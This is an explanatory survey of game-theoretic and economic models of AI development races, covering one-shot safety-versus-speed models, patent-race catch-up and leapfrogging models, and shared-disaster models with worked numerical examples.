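# Catching up and overtaking in AI development races

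## Leaders, laggards and the basic model of an AI race

An AI development race is a competition between companies, or between states, to be the first to build a much more capable AI system. Economists and political scientists study such races with the tools they use for patent contests and arms races. Most of the worry about these races concerns safety. Testing a system and learning to control it takes time and money, and a developer that fears a rival will finish first has a reason to skimp on this work. The strength of that incentive depends on the rivals' relative positions and on whether their order can still change.

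Suppose developer A is a year ahead of developer B. If B can never catch up, A can spend some months of its lead on safety without risking its position, and B may as well give up. If B can catch up, it may draw level while A spends those months on safety. B then has a reason to stay in the race, and perhaps to cut corners. But A also has something to gain from a deal with B, which it didn't when B was no threat. These effects oppose each other, and it isn't obvious in advance which is stronger.

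### Terms and tools

The leader is the developer ahead at a given moment, and the laggard (some papers write "follower") is the one behind. The gap is the distance between them in capability, knowledge or time. Catch-up means that the laggard narrows the gap, whether or not it closes it. Leapfrogging means that the laggard overtakes the leader in the knowledge or capability that decides the race.

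A laggard can also win without leapfrogging the leader. Suppose the leader has a 3% chance each month of making the decisive discovery and the laggard has a 2% chance. The laggard will get there first in about two races out of five, without ever knowing more than the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) reserves the term "leapfrogging" for overtaking in accumulated research knowledge and calls the other case getting lucky. In the paper's model, whether a laggard competes at all depends on this distinction.

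Those monthly chances are hazard rates. A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Race models use hazard rates for disasters as well as discoveries. If the disaster hazard is a steady 10% a year, the chance of getting through a decade without a disaster is about 37%.

A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year values a profit of 100 ten years from now at about 37 today. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two AI firms whose profits end permanently if disaster strikes, so each firm discounts future profits both for its impatience and for the chance that it won't survive to collect them. If the discount rate and the disaster rate are both 10% a year, the same profit is worth about 14. A higher risk of disaster therefore reduces the value a firm places on future profits, just as greater impatience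 would.

A developer's incentive to be careful depends heavily on who suffers the disaster. A risk is private when it falls only on the developer that took it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses private risk in a race game where language models play rival AI companies, so a company's unsafe choices add to its own risk but not to its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume a shared disaster, in which everyone loses regardless of who caused it. Shared risk gives a reckless developer less reason to hold back, because part of the harm falls on others, but it also gives each developer a stake in how careful its rival is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: discounting, the share of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest for the prize.

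In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the moves available to them, and what each player gets from every combination of moves. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the definition doesn't determine which one they will choose. Similarly, all-out competition and mutual restraint may both be stable in an AI race under identical conditions.

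A model of a race that unfolds over time also needs a state, the list of facts that still affect what can happen next. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the state consists of the two firms' capabilities and the level that safety work has reached. A Markov strategy assigns a move to each state, regardless of how the players got there. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, all players use such strategies and none can gain by departing from its own in any state, including states that the race never reaches. Covering the unreached states rules out empty threats, because each player must be willing to carry out its plan if one of those states arises.

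A drawback of Markov perfect equilibrium is that players ignore past behavior that doesn't affect the current state. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, describe the principle as "bygones are bygones". If a rival broke a promise last year and the breach left the state as it would have been anyway, play goes on as if the promise had been kept. Real companies and governments remember broken promises, so economists also look at subgame-perfect equilibria, which still exclude empty threats but let players respond to the whole history.

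### A race with a single move

The best-known model of an AI race needs almost none of this machinery. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let every team decide once. (The paper first appeared as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.)

Each team has a fixed capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, a one-for-one trade-off between safety and performance. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and what happens next depends only on that team's safety level. With probability s the AI works and the winner receives 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and all teams receive 0.

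A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e. Here e is enmity, the team's loss when a rival wins safely as a fraction of its loss from a disaster. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

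Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the gap between them is Δ (Armstrong and colleagues also solve versions with hidden capabilities). The leader chooses a safety level s. If the laggard concedes, the leader wins and then succeeds with probability s, so the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − e)s.

Alternatively, the laggard can undercut the leader by cutting its own precautions enough to close the whole gap, which requires a safety level just below s − Δ. It then has the higher score and wins. Since a winner's expected payoff equals its own safety level, the laggard expects slightly less than s − Δ.

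The laggard is indifferent when the two are equal:

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader can set its safety level as high as the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1 (total safety), without giving the laggard a reason to undercut it on safety. If the leader is more careful than this, the laggard does better by undercutting and wins the race. Armstrong and colleagues state this formula for the top team with a one-line justification, and Bova and colleagues, who write the payoffs out in full, also give it.

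With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The numbers are easy to check. By conceding, the laggard expects half of 0.4, which is 0.2. To win it would have to go just below 0.4 − 0.2, which is also worth 0.2. Had the leader tried for a safety level of 0.6, conceding would have been worth 0.3 to the laggard and undercutting nearly 0.4, and the leader would have lost the race. Widen the gap to 0.5 and the leader can choose full safety. The chance of disaster for some other combinations, from the same formula:

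| Gap | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In this model, then, the close race is the dangerous one. At a gap of zero, any enmity at all drives safety to nothing.

The laggard never wins, but its choice of safety level strongly influences the leader's. In the first example, the leader has no reason to add precautions only if the laggard chooses a safety level of 0.2, where the two scores tie (counting a tie as a win for the leader). Any extra precaution would then make the leader lose. Lower safety levels for the leader, down to 0.2, are also equilibria if the laggard chooses an even lower level. The published formula gives the safest of these equilibria, so 60% is the lowest risk the set-up allows.

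Armstrong and colleagues then average over many possible races, with each team's capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is no larger than the enmity, e, the average chance of disaster among n teams is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). Since µ/(n + 1) is the average gap between the best two teams, this is the same rule as before, one minus the gap divided by enmity. With µ and e both at 1, two teams face a 67% chance of disaster and five teams 83%. Extra competitors raise the risk because the best two teams tend to be closer together when there are more teams. The extra teams' own carelessness doesn't add to the risk, since only the winner's safety counts.

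The conclusion about close races depends on the strong assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the margin. When competitors are nearly level, a tiny cut in safety is therefore enough to win the whole prize. Roussel and colleagues model two states that either pause or race, and similarly find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the states are closely matched. But they build on Armstrong and colleagues' framework, and their states also choose only once. The agreement shows that the result holds when the available choices change, but it is weak evidence about races in which competitors can react to each other.

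### What a single move leaves out

Each competitor in this model moves only once, so none can respond to a rival's decision or punish it. Because capabilities are fixed before the race starts, the laggard can't catch up by learning or copying. It can win only by being reckless, and it never wins when capabilities are public.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one could have "a dynamic process to determine the outcome", but they leave it aside because they consider the simple model enough to gain useful insights. In their conclusion, they describe a race over time in which each team gradually reduces its precautions until they reach the equilibrium. This could explain how teams arrive at the numbers above, but it assumes that they can respond to a rival's reductions only by making further reductions of their own. A developer that expects to face the same rival next year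 could also threaten, wait or offer terms.

Researchers still use the one-shot approach. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses how firms divide resources between speed and safety, and Fudenberg and Koh class it with Armstrong and colleagues' paper as a static game with once-and-for-all decisions. This may be a good simplification for studying market structure, such as the number of firms, but it cannot show a laggard catching up during a race. One can only compare two separate races, one with a gap of 0.5 and one with a gap of 0.2, and note that the second has a 60% chance of disaster while the first has none.

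A leader whose lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2 is in a different position from one whose lead was always 0.2, because it could have seen the change coming. It might have finished early, while its lead was still large enough for full safety, or spent money to extend the lead. The laggard, if it expected to catch up through ordinary work, might not have wanted to gamble in the meantime. The formula leaves out these choices, which don't all change the risk in the same direction.

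It is unclear how a chance to catch up affects safety. A laggard that has time to catch up may be more patient. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up. It is equally unclear whether the leader would hold back. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe, while the laggard races on because it sees a small window to overtake. A one-shot game cannot show whether the leader would still pause if it could watch the laggard approach and speed up again in time. Nor can it show whether rivals who move repeatedly would cooperate. The threat of a renewed race might hold a deal together, provided that each can see what the other is doing and that the laggard values the deal more than its chance of getting ahead.

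## When a follower keeps competing: models of patent races

In a patent race, firms pay for research until one of them makes a discovery and takes most or all of the reward. Economists have modelled these races since at least the late 1970s. Unlike single-move models, many of these models let firms watch each other and change course during the race. Their results don't all agree, but the models explain fairly precisely when a laggard keeps competing and when it gives up.

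Fudenberg and colleagues argue that a laggard needs some prospect of becoming the favorite to stay in the race, and that a decent chance of winning is not enough without it. They make the case with three small models, which differ in whether and how the laggard can get ahead of the leader in knowledge.

### A head start that nobody can overcome

Suppose two firms pursue the same patent and one of them started earlier. A firm's experience is the time it has spent on research, and its hazard rate of discovery rises with experience. Both firms spend at the same fixed rate, so the follower can't speed up its research by spending more. As long as the leader keeps going, the follower has less experience and a smaller chance of success, although it might still win by luck.

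A firm with no rival would expect to profit from pursuing the patent. If two firms stay in the race until the discovery, each expects to lose money, so one of them has to drop out. A firm that drops out cannot re-enter.

Research gets more productive with experience, so each firm has a break-even point, after which staying to the end is worthwhile even if its rival stays too. If this point comes after about three years and the leader has a one-month head start, the leader reaches it a month before the laggard and from then on has no reason to leave. The laggard, which hasn't reached its own break-even point, would lose money by staying against a rival that is certain to stay, so it quits.

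One week before the leader breaks even, it would lose money if both firms stayed forever, but it stays because it knows the laggard will quit in a week. The laggard can work this out too. If it stayed, it would pay for another week of research, with a chance of discovery worth less than the week's cost, and then quit anyway, so it quits now. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the day the laggard was deciding whether to start, so it never starts.

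Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption. Preemption means making rivals give up by getting ahead of them, and ε stands for an arbitrarily small amount. A one-day lead would work as well as a one-month lead. The laggard stays out even though discovery depends partly on luck and the laggard's odds might be almost as good as the leader's.

The argument depends heavily on two of its assumptions. The first is that the patent isn't valuable enough for both firms to profit. If it were, both would stay in the race despite the head start. The second is that empty threats don't work. If the laggard could bind itself to continue no matter what, the leader would face a certain loss and quit.

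The result is even stronger in races without luck. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If competition affects the winner at all, it does so only in the first stage.

### Luck in an early stage

Research often involves intermediate results, and a trailing firm that gets lucky with one of them can take the lead. In a two-stage version of the race, a firm must make a preliminary invention, such as working out the basic concept, before it can start on a patentable design. Everyone learns immediately when a firm completes the first stage. As before, a firm's chances in the first stage grow with experience, but in the second stage they are constant and equal for both firms.

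A hypothetical example helps explain how the laggard gets a chance to compete. Suppose the patent is worth 100, the second stage costs 10 a year and gives a firm a 20% hazard rate of success, and the firms discount the future at 5%. A firm alone in the second stage makes an expected profit of 10 a year (20% of 100, minus the cost) until it succeeds. Its position is worth 40, which is that profit divided by the sum of the discount and hazard rates, 0.25. If both firms are in the second stage, the combined hazard rate doubles to 40%, so each firm's position is worth only 10/0.45, or about 22.

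Suppose also that the first stage costs 5 a year, and that the leader has a 16% hazard rate of completing it and the laggard 14%. (In the paper these rates rise with experience, but here they stay fixed to simplify the arithmetic.) If the leader finishes first, the laggard can at best join it in the second stage. That chance is worth 14% of 22, or 3.1 a year, which is less than the cost of 5, so the laggard quits.

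But the leader would also quit if the laggard finished the first stage before it, because the leader's prospects would then be worth 16% of 22, or 3.6 a year. Whichever firm finishes the first stage first can therefore expect to have the second stage to itself, a position worth 40. For the laggard, a 14% chance of 40 is worth 5.6 a year, more than the cost of 5, so it competes. It finishes the first stage before the leader in 14 races out of 30.

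In those races the follower leapfrogs the leader, whose extra experience in the first stage becomes worthless. As in the head-start model, both firms would lose money if they both stayed in the race until the patent was won. They compete anyway because one of them will stop paying as soon as the first stage ends.

When experience keeps growing, a firm that has spent long enough in the first stage no longer quits when its rival completes it, because the firm expects to complete it soon too. Winning the first stage is then worth less, since it no longer drives the rival out. Fudenberg and colleagues find that the laggard may quit at the start, compete for a limited time, or carry on indefinitely unless the leader completes the first stage early, depending on the costs and hazard rates.

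### Progress that rivals see late

A follower can also catch up by moving before the leader notices. In Fudenberg and colleagues' last model, the research itself involves no luck, but competitors see each other's progress only after a delay, called a monitoring lag.

Each firm needs a certain number of steps to make the discovery. In each period a firm can stand still, go slowly (one step) or go fast (two steps), and it learns what its rival did only after the period ends. If both firms make the discovery in the same period, the one that has taken more steps in total gets the patent, and a coin toss settles a tie. Going fast costs more than twice as much as going slowly, so a firm without a rival would always go slowly.

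With a prize of 10, a cost of 2 for going fast and a cost of 0.8 for going slowly, a laggard two or more steps behind quits. Even if it went fast while the leader went slowly, it would still be behind next period. Being behind has an expected value of zero in this model, so the laggard would bear the cost of going fast for no expected gain.

The outcome is less settled when the laggard is only one step behind. Suppose the leader has two steps left and the laggard three. If the leader were certain to go slowly, the laggard would go fast and draw level, with one step left each. Both would then go fast, each paying 2 for an even chance of winning 10, so being level is worth 5 − 2 = 3. That is more than the 2 the laggard would pay to catch up. But if the leader expected the laggard to chase, it would go fast, finish at once and leave the laggard with nothing. If the laggard expected that, it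 would quit. The leader could then save money by going slowly if it were certain the laggard would quit, but this would again give the laggard a reason to chase.

No pair of predictable choices is stable, so both firms randomize, each with just the probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. Let p be the probability that the leader goes slowly. Chasing costs the laggard 2 and gets it level, a position worth 3, only if the leader goes slowly. Quitting gets it zero. The laggard is therefore indifferent when

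3p − 2 = 0, which gives p = 2/3.

Let q be the probability that the laggard quits. By going fast the leader wins for certain and makes 10 − 2 = 8. If it goes slowly and the laggard quits, it wins with two slow steps and makes 10 − 1.6 = 8.4. If it goes slowly and the laggard chases, it pays 0.8 and ends up level, which is worth 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. The leader is indifferent when

8.4q + 2.2(1 − q) = 8, which gives q = 5.8/6.2, or about 0.94.

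The leader can gain only 0.4 by going slowly and risks losing 5.8, so a 6% chance of pursuit is enough to make it go fast a third of the time. The laggard pursues while the leader is going slowly in only about 4% of races, and it wins half of those, or roughly one race in fifty. This small chance of losing has a large effect on how hard the leader works.

When the firms are level and each has four steps or fewer left, both go fast every period until one of them wins the coin toss. In this model, effort is highest when the firms are level, lower and less predictable when they are one step apart, and the same as that of a firm without a rival when they are two steps apart.

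### Larger prizes and shorter lags

The same equations give the probabilities for other positions and for a larger prize:

| Steps left (leader, laggard) | Leader goes slowly, prize 10 | Laggard quits, prize 10 | Leader goes slowly, prize 14 | Laggard quits, prize 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 40% | 76% | 29% | 83% |
| 2, 3 | 67% | 94% | 40% | 95% |
| 3, 4 | 67% | 90% | 40% | 94% |
| 4, 5 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 95% |
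| 5, 6 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 95% |

With a larger prize, the contest can start earlier in the race. With a prize of 10, a laggard one step behind competes only if the leader has three or fewer steps left. With a prize of 14, it may still compete when the leader has five steps left. The leader also works harder wherever there is a contest. When the firms are two or more steps apart, the size of the prize makes no difference.

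Fudenberg and colleagues add that a larger prize raises the laggard's expected effort and makes leapfrogging more likely. They don't show the derivation, and their equations support only part of this claim. A larger prize makes catching up possible earlier in the race but less likely near the end. At positions that were already contested, the laggard quits slightly more often. This is because the leader still saves only 0.4 by going slowly against a laggard that quits but loses more if the laggard draws level, so an even smaller chance of pursuit gives it enough reason to go fast. With two steps left for the leader and three for the laggard, the larger prize lowers the laggard's chance of drawing level from about 4% to 2%. With four and five steps left, it raises that chance from zero to about 3%.

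A shorter monitoring lag hurts the laggard. Suppose the firms can see each other's progress twice as often, and in each of these shorter periods they can cover half the distance at half the cost. The largest gap from which a laggard will compete also halves. A laggard one full step behind would have competed before, but it is now two half-steps behind and quits. As the lag shrinks towards zero, so does the largest gap from which a laggard will compete, until any lead is enough to drive it out. ε-preemption can therefore occur even when firms can vary their speed, provided that the leader can see the laggard speeding up in time to respond.

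In this example, the laggard expects no profit whether or not it chases the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues don't insist on this result. A laggard could expect a profit from staying in the race if the discovery also depended on luck and the lag were long enough.

### Whether the gap grows or shrinks

These models give firms very little choice about how hard to work. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) lets two firms choose any level of effort in a race with two equally difficult stages. Each firm sees immediately when the other completes a stage.

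How hard a firm works depends on what it would gain from a breakthrough now. The simplest case has no discounting or fixed costs, and the cost of effort rises with its square. When both firms have reached the final stage, each firm's position is worth 33% of the prize, so finishing would gain it the other 67%. When only one firm has reached the final stage, its position is worth 62%, so finishing would gain it only 38%. The laggard's position is worth 8%, and a breakthrough would bring it level and raise that to 33%, a gain of 25% of the prize.

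Effort is proportional to these gains, so the leader works about one and a half times as hard as the laggard. If the laggard catches up, the leader increases its effort by about three quarters, and the former laggard works more than two and a half times as hard as before. Both have more at stake when they are level, and each also works harder in response to the other's extra effort.

In Grossman and Shapiro's model, the leader always works harder than the laggard, and both speed up when the laggard draws level. When one firm first pulls ahead, it may speed up because it has made progress or relax because its rival is weaker. In most of their simulations, the leader worked harder than before and the laggard less hard. The laggard was most likely to quit when the prize was small, fixed costs were large or the firms discounted the future heavily.

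Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added technological uncertainty to a race between two competitors and reached similar conclusions. In their model, the leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap narrows. *Racing Under Uncertainty* is a later continuous-time version in which the competitors may differ. In the cases that can be solved exactly, being behind again discourages the laggard. If the leader works harder, its lead tends to grow, a pattern economists call increasing dominance. The laggard can still catch up through luck, but the luck has to outweigh the leader's greater effort.

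But a follower sometimes has more to gain than the leader has to lose. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) studied two firms whose profits depend on the current gap between them. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined payoff. Suppose that a firm far ahead earns 100 a year and its follower nothing, while level firms earn 30 each. The leader would lose 70 if the follower drew level, and the follower would gain only 30, so the leader has more reason to work and the gap tends to grow. If the leader earned only 80 and level firms earned 50 each, the leader would lose 30 and the follower would gain 50, so the follower would have more reason to work and the gap would tend to shrink.

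If both firms can relax once one of them is far enough ahead, the lower cost of effort is another force that widens the gap. Budd and colleagues also found that expectations about effort can reinforce themselves. In some equilibria, the laggard works harder than the leader even though all the other forces favor the leader.

Even if both firms spend the same amount, the gap between them can grow because of how they spend it. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), the firms choose between two research paths. If they take the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same, but if they take different paths, their results are independent and the gap can grow or shrink. A firm far ahead has more to lose than to gain from a change in the gap, so it would like to copy the laggard, while the laggard has more to gain and would like to take a different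 path.

When one path is slightly better than the other, the leader takes the better path more often and the laggard takes the worse one more often. The laggard gives up some expected progress for a chance of catching up, and on average it falls further behind. This result is fairly fragile, because both firms take the same path if it is much better. Cabral also suspects that races with more than two competitors would work differently, as they do in sailing, where a leading boat can protect its lead by copying one rival's moves but can't easily do this against several.

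The clearest case for a laggard that works harder comes from *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), which set out to explain evidence that some firms try to catch up. In this model, a firm's hazard rate of discovery depends on both its current research and its accumulated knowledge, which can fade, for instance when experienced researchers leave. The equations have no exact solution, so Doraszelski solved them numerically for a range of examples.

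A firm with a large stock of knowledge tends to cut its spending because it still has a good chance of success if it does. The laggard has less knowledge to rely on, so it eventually works harder than the leader. Early in the race, though, the laggard may work less if each addition to knowledge is more useful than the one before. Unlike in the multistage models, total spending isn't necessarily highest when the firms are level.

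The models differ mostly in what a lead consists of. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a leader has completed a stage, but its chance of completing the next one depends entirely on what it spends now, so it makes no progress if it stops. In Doraszelski's, past work keeps contributing to the chance of discovery, so the leader can ease off. Past work also helps in the head-start model, but there the laggard can't work faster than the leader, and the prize can't support both of them.

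Applying these results to an AI race would therefore require knowing how much a developer's lead keeps helping it when it slows down, and whether a dominant developer earns more than two evenly matched ones earn together. Increasing dominance is a common result in this literature, but the assumptions needed to reverse it are not unusual.

### Keeping progress secret

In the monitoring-lag model, secrecy makes competition more intense because the laggard can approach unseen and the leader sometimes hurries in case the laggard is close. Secrecy can have the opposite effect when the firms' main decision is when to stop improving an invention and file for a patent. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models firms that already have something to patent and can keep improving it. Improvements arrive at random, so waiting may produce a more valuable patent,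 but the rival may file first.

If progress is public, each firm can see when its rival is about to file and wants to file just before. The rival anticipates this and wants to file earlier still, so both become willing to patent less valuable innovations for fear of losing the race. If progress is private, neither firm knows how close the other is, so each has much less reason to file early. Each firm sets a minimum value an innovation must reach before it will file, and lowers that minimum over time as it grows more worried that its rival is close to filing. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that, under fairly general conditions, secret races last longer on average than public ones.

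In this model, stronger patent rights can also delay filing. They raise the value of both the current innovation and a better future one, and the second effect can be larger when research is costly enough. A bigger prize can therefore give a firm a reason to wait, whereas in Fudenberg and colleagues' model it makes the leader hurry.

The two models are compatible. Better information about rivals discourages a laggard from secretly speeding up and lets the leader work at a normal pace. It can also make firms that already have something worth patenting rush to file. Which model applies to an AI developer depends on whether it is deciding how hard to work on its next system or how long to keep improving one it could already release.

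### The cost of competition in a patent race

These models show how competition changes both spending and the time to discovery. In the monitoring-lag race with a prize of 10, two level firms with four steps left both go fast for two periods. Together they spend 8, and one of them gets nothing. A single firm would have spent 3.2 and taken four periods. Society is worse off unless making the discovery two periods earlier is worth the extra 4.8. Grossman and Shapiro also note that if the winner's reward equals the benefit to society, competing firms spend too much on research.

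Competing firms can also lose value by filing for patents too early. Hopenhayn and Squintani compare such firms with a team that shares its results and profits. When each firm's progress affects only its own payoff, the competitors file before they have made improvements that the team would have waited for. Secrecy reduces the firms' loss by making them less afraid to wait.

These patent-race models leave out safety. Effort only speeds up discovery, at the firm's own expense. A firm can't move faster by skipping precautions, and the discovery can't harm anyone. Harris and Vickers's finding that effort rises as the gap narrows means that close rivals spend more on research, which would be good if the discovery were valuable enough. For a narrower gap to increase danger, a model also needs a trade-off between safety and performance, and a possible disaster that harms every competitor. A laggard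 that quits a patent race loses only what it has already spent, but quitting wouldn't protect it from a disaster caused by the leader.

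## When a laggard takes dangerous risks: models with a shared disaster

In a race where a disaster would harm every competitor, a laggard that keeps competing may win, but it may also cause the disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working draft from November 2022, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when a laggard would take that risk. They conclude that the decision depends mainly on how much the laggard hates to lose, how well its inferior technology works, and how much it could gain by waiting.

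### Three levels of knowledge

Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon, that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. The laggard can therefore catch up or overtake by luck, but it can't improve its odds by spending more.

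In every period, each state either waits or deploys the technology. A state at level 2 can deploy a level-2 version or a weaker level-1 version that it understands better. A state at level 1 can deploy only the level-1 version. The race ends as soon as one state reaches level 3, because that state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

Below level 3, an attempt can end in victory, cause a disaster that harms both states, or have no effect, in which case the race goes on. A level-2 version is less likely than a level-1 version to have no effect. The chance of disaster depends on how well the state understands what it deploys. It is higher for the strongest version a state can build than for a version one level below its knowledge, so a level-1 version is more likely to cause a disaster when deployed by a state at level 1 than by a state at level 2.

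If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the stronger version goes first, and a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally strong. The second state goes only if the first attempt leads to neither a win nor a disaster. This gives a leader an extra reason to hurry, because winning prevents its rival from causing a disaster.

A state receives 0 if it wins, −e if its rival wins safely and −1 if there is a disaster. As in the one-shot model, e stands for enmity. It is below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. If nobody ever deploys, each state receives a payoff between −e and 0. Stafford and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria in which both states follow the same plan and don't randomize. Where there are several, they report the one with the lowest chance of disaster, though real rivals might settle on a riskier one.

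### When a gamble pays

A one-shot example, much simpler than the model, explains most of the laggard's choice. Suppose that an attempt brings disaster with probability 0.2, victory with probability 0.3 and no change with probability 0.5. A laggard that is otherwise sure to lose expects a loss of e if it waits. If it gambles, it expects a loss of 0.2 from disaster, plus half of e because half the time nothing changes and it loses anyway. Gambling is better when

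0.2 + 0.5e < e, which gives e > 0.4.

At an enmity of 0.6, gambling costs 0.5 and waiting costs 0.6, so the laggard gambles.

Suppose that a laggard that waits has an 80% chance of catching up, and that it then has an even chance of winning. Its expected loss after catching up is 0.3, half the 0.6 it loses if it stays behind. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the laggard waits. It would wait even if a failed attempt left its chance of catching up intact, since the expected loss from gambling would then be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.38.

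The threshold of 0.4 is the share of decisive attempts that end in disaster (0.2 out of 0.5). If a failed attempt leaves the laggard where it was, the laggard gambles whenever its expected loss from waiting exceeds this share. At an enmity of 0.6, it gambles when its chance of drawing level is below two-thirds.

Suppose instead that the laggard's technology is so poor that an attempt brings victory only 2% of the time but still brings disaster 20% of the time. The share is then 91%, and even a laggard that hates its rival will usually give up. Stafford and colleagues compare the three situations to a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they may be caught, and runners far behind accept defeat. A runner who is moderately far behind can still win, but only by cheating.

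### When a close race is safer

A laggard that reaches level 2 is more likely to win than before, and it can deploy the level-1 version with a lower risk of disaster. Whether the race becomes safer depends on what the laggard was doing while it was behind. If it was waiting, there is now a second state that may deploy, but if it was gambling, a reckless competitor has become more careful.

For a range of settings, Stafford and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the product of enmity and "low-tech performance", the chance that a level-1 attempt is decisive, whether through victory or disaster. When this product is very low, both states wait until they have mastered the technology, and there is no risk. Above a first threshold, the laggard still waits while it is behind, and a close race is riskier than one with a gap. Above a second threshold, the laggard gambles, and a race with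 a gap is riskier than a close one.

The first of these thresholds follows from the rule in the one-shot example. If level rivals both wait for mastery, each has an even chance of losing and expects a loss of e/2. Deploying the safer version is worthwhile when that expected loss exceeds the share of decisive attempts that end in disaster. So enmity times low-tech performance must be more than twice the safer version's disaster risk.

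The draft's own comparison uses a disaster risk of 11% for the strongest version a state can build and 1% for a version one level below its knowledge. A level-2 version is decisive 25% of the time, and a state has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level. With a low-tech performance of 14%, the model gives these results:

| Enmity | Laggard at level 1 | Chance of disaster, leader at 2 and laggard at 1 | Chance of disaster, both at 2 |
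|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Deploys | 41% | 7% |

The laggard begins to gamble at an enmity of about 0.8, even though each attempt has an 11% chance of disaster and only a 3% chance of victory. At an enmity of 0.9, it already expects a loss of about 0.84, so a disaster would add only 0.16 to that loss, while a victory would avoid all of it. Gambling rather than waiting raises its chance of winning the race from less than 3% to about 11%, and the chance of disaster from 7% to 41%.

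The laggard's gamble hurts the leader more than it helps the laggard. The leader's expected loss is 0.51, compared with 0.09 if the laggard waited. Holding back would increase the leader's loss because the laggard would keep trying, so the leader deploys too.

At an enmity of 0.5, the close race is riskier in theory, but the difference is too small to matter. It is much larger in another of the draft's examples, where enmity is 0.3 and a level-2 version works far better than a level-1 version. If the strongest version carries an 18% risk of disaster, the overall chance of disaster is about 9% when one state is ahead and 19% when the states are tied.

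These examples differ mainly in how much evenly matched rivals gain by taking risks. In the first, a state at level 2 that moves from the safer version to the strongest one raises its chance of victory from 13% to 14% per attempt and its risk of disaster from 1% to 11%. The gain isn't worth the added risk, so evenly matched rivals stay careful even when they hate each other. In the second, the same move raises the chance of victory from 45% to 77% and the risk of disaster from 5% to 18%, and evenly matched rivals make it.

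The one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues is an extreme case of the second kind, because the smallest cut in safety decides a race between equally capable teams. Its conclusion that close races are more dangerous therefore depends largely on how little safety a competitor must give up to improve performance. A close race between bitter rivals can be fairly safe, but only if the last bit of performance requires a large cut in safety and adds little to the chance of winning.

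Stafford and colleagues test their findings by changing the model in several ways. They get the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, although the leader then has no reason to rush to prevent its rival's accident. The pattern is also similar when even level 3 carries risk. In that version, a large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are high. With three states, having one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, having two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

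In all these versions, the rate of progress is fixed and research costs nothing, so a laggard can't spend more to catch up, as it can in many patent-race models, and a leader can't protect itself by working faster. The race also never ends merely because one side is too far ahead. Stafford and colleagues suspect that if it did, competitors would cut the most corners just before that point.

### Safer technology, bolder deployment

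People who feel safer sometimes take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. A driver with a seatbelt may drive a little faster, which offsets some of the protection. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive model of AI competition, points out that the effect usually cancels only part of a safety measure's benefit. Competition strengthens the effect, because a company can use the extra safety to deploy a more capable system and beat its rivals.

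Stafford and colleagues find that the effect can be large enough to make a race more dangerous. In their example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. The safer version always carries a 5% risk of disaster, and they vary the risk of the strongest version each state can build. When this risk is above about 20%, neither state deploys while there is a gap, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the safer version. Between about 17% and 20%, both deploy their strongest version instead if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both deploy their strongest version throughout the race.

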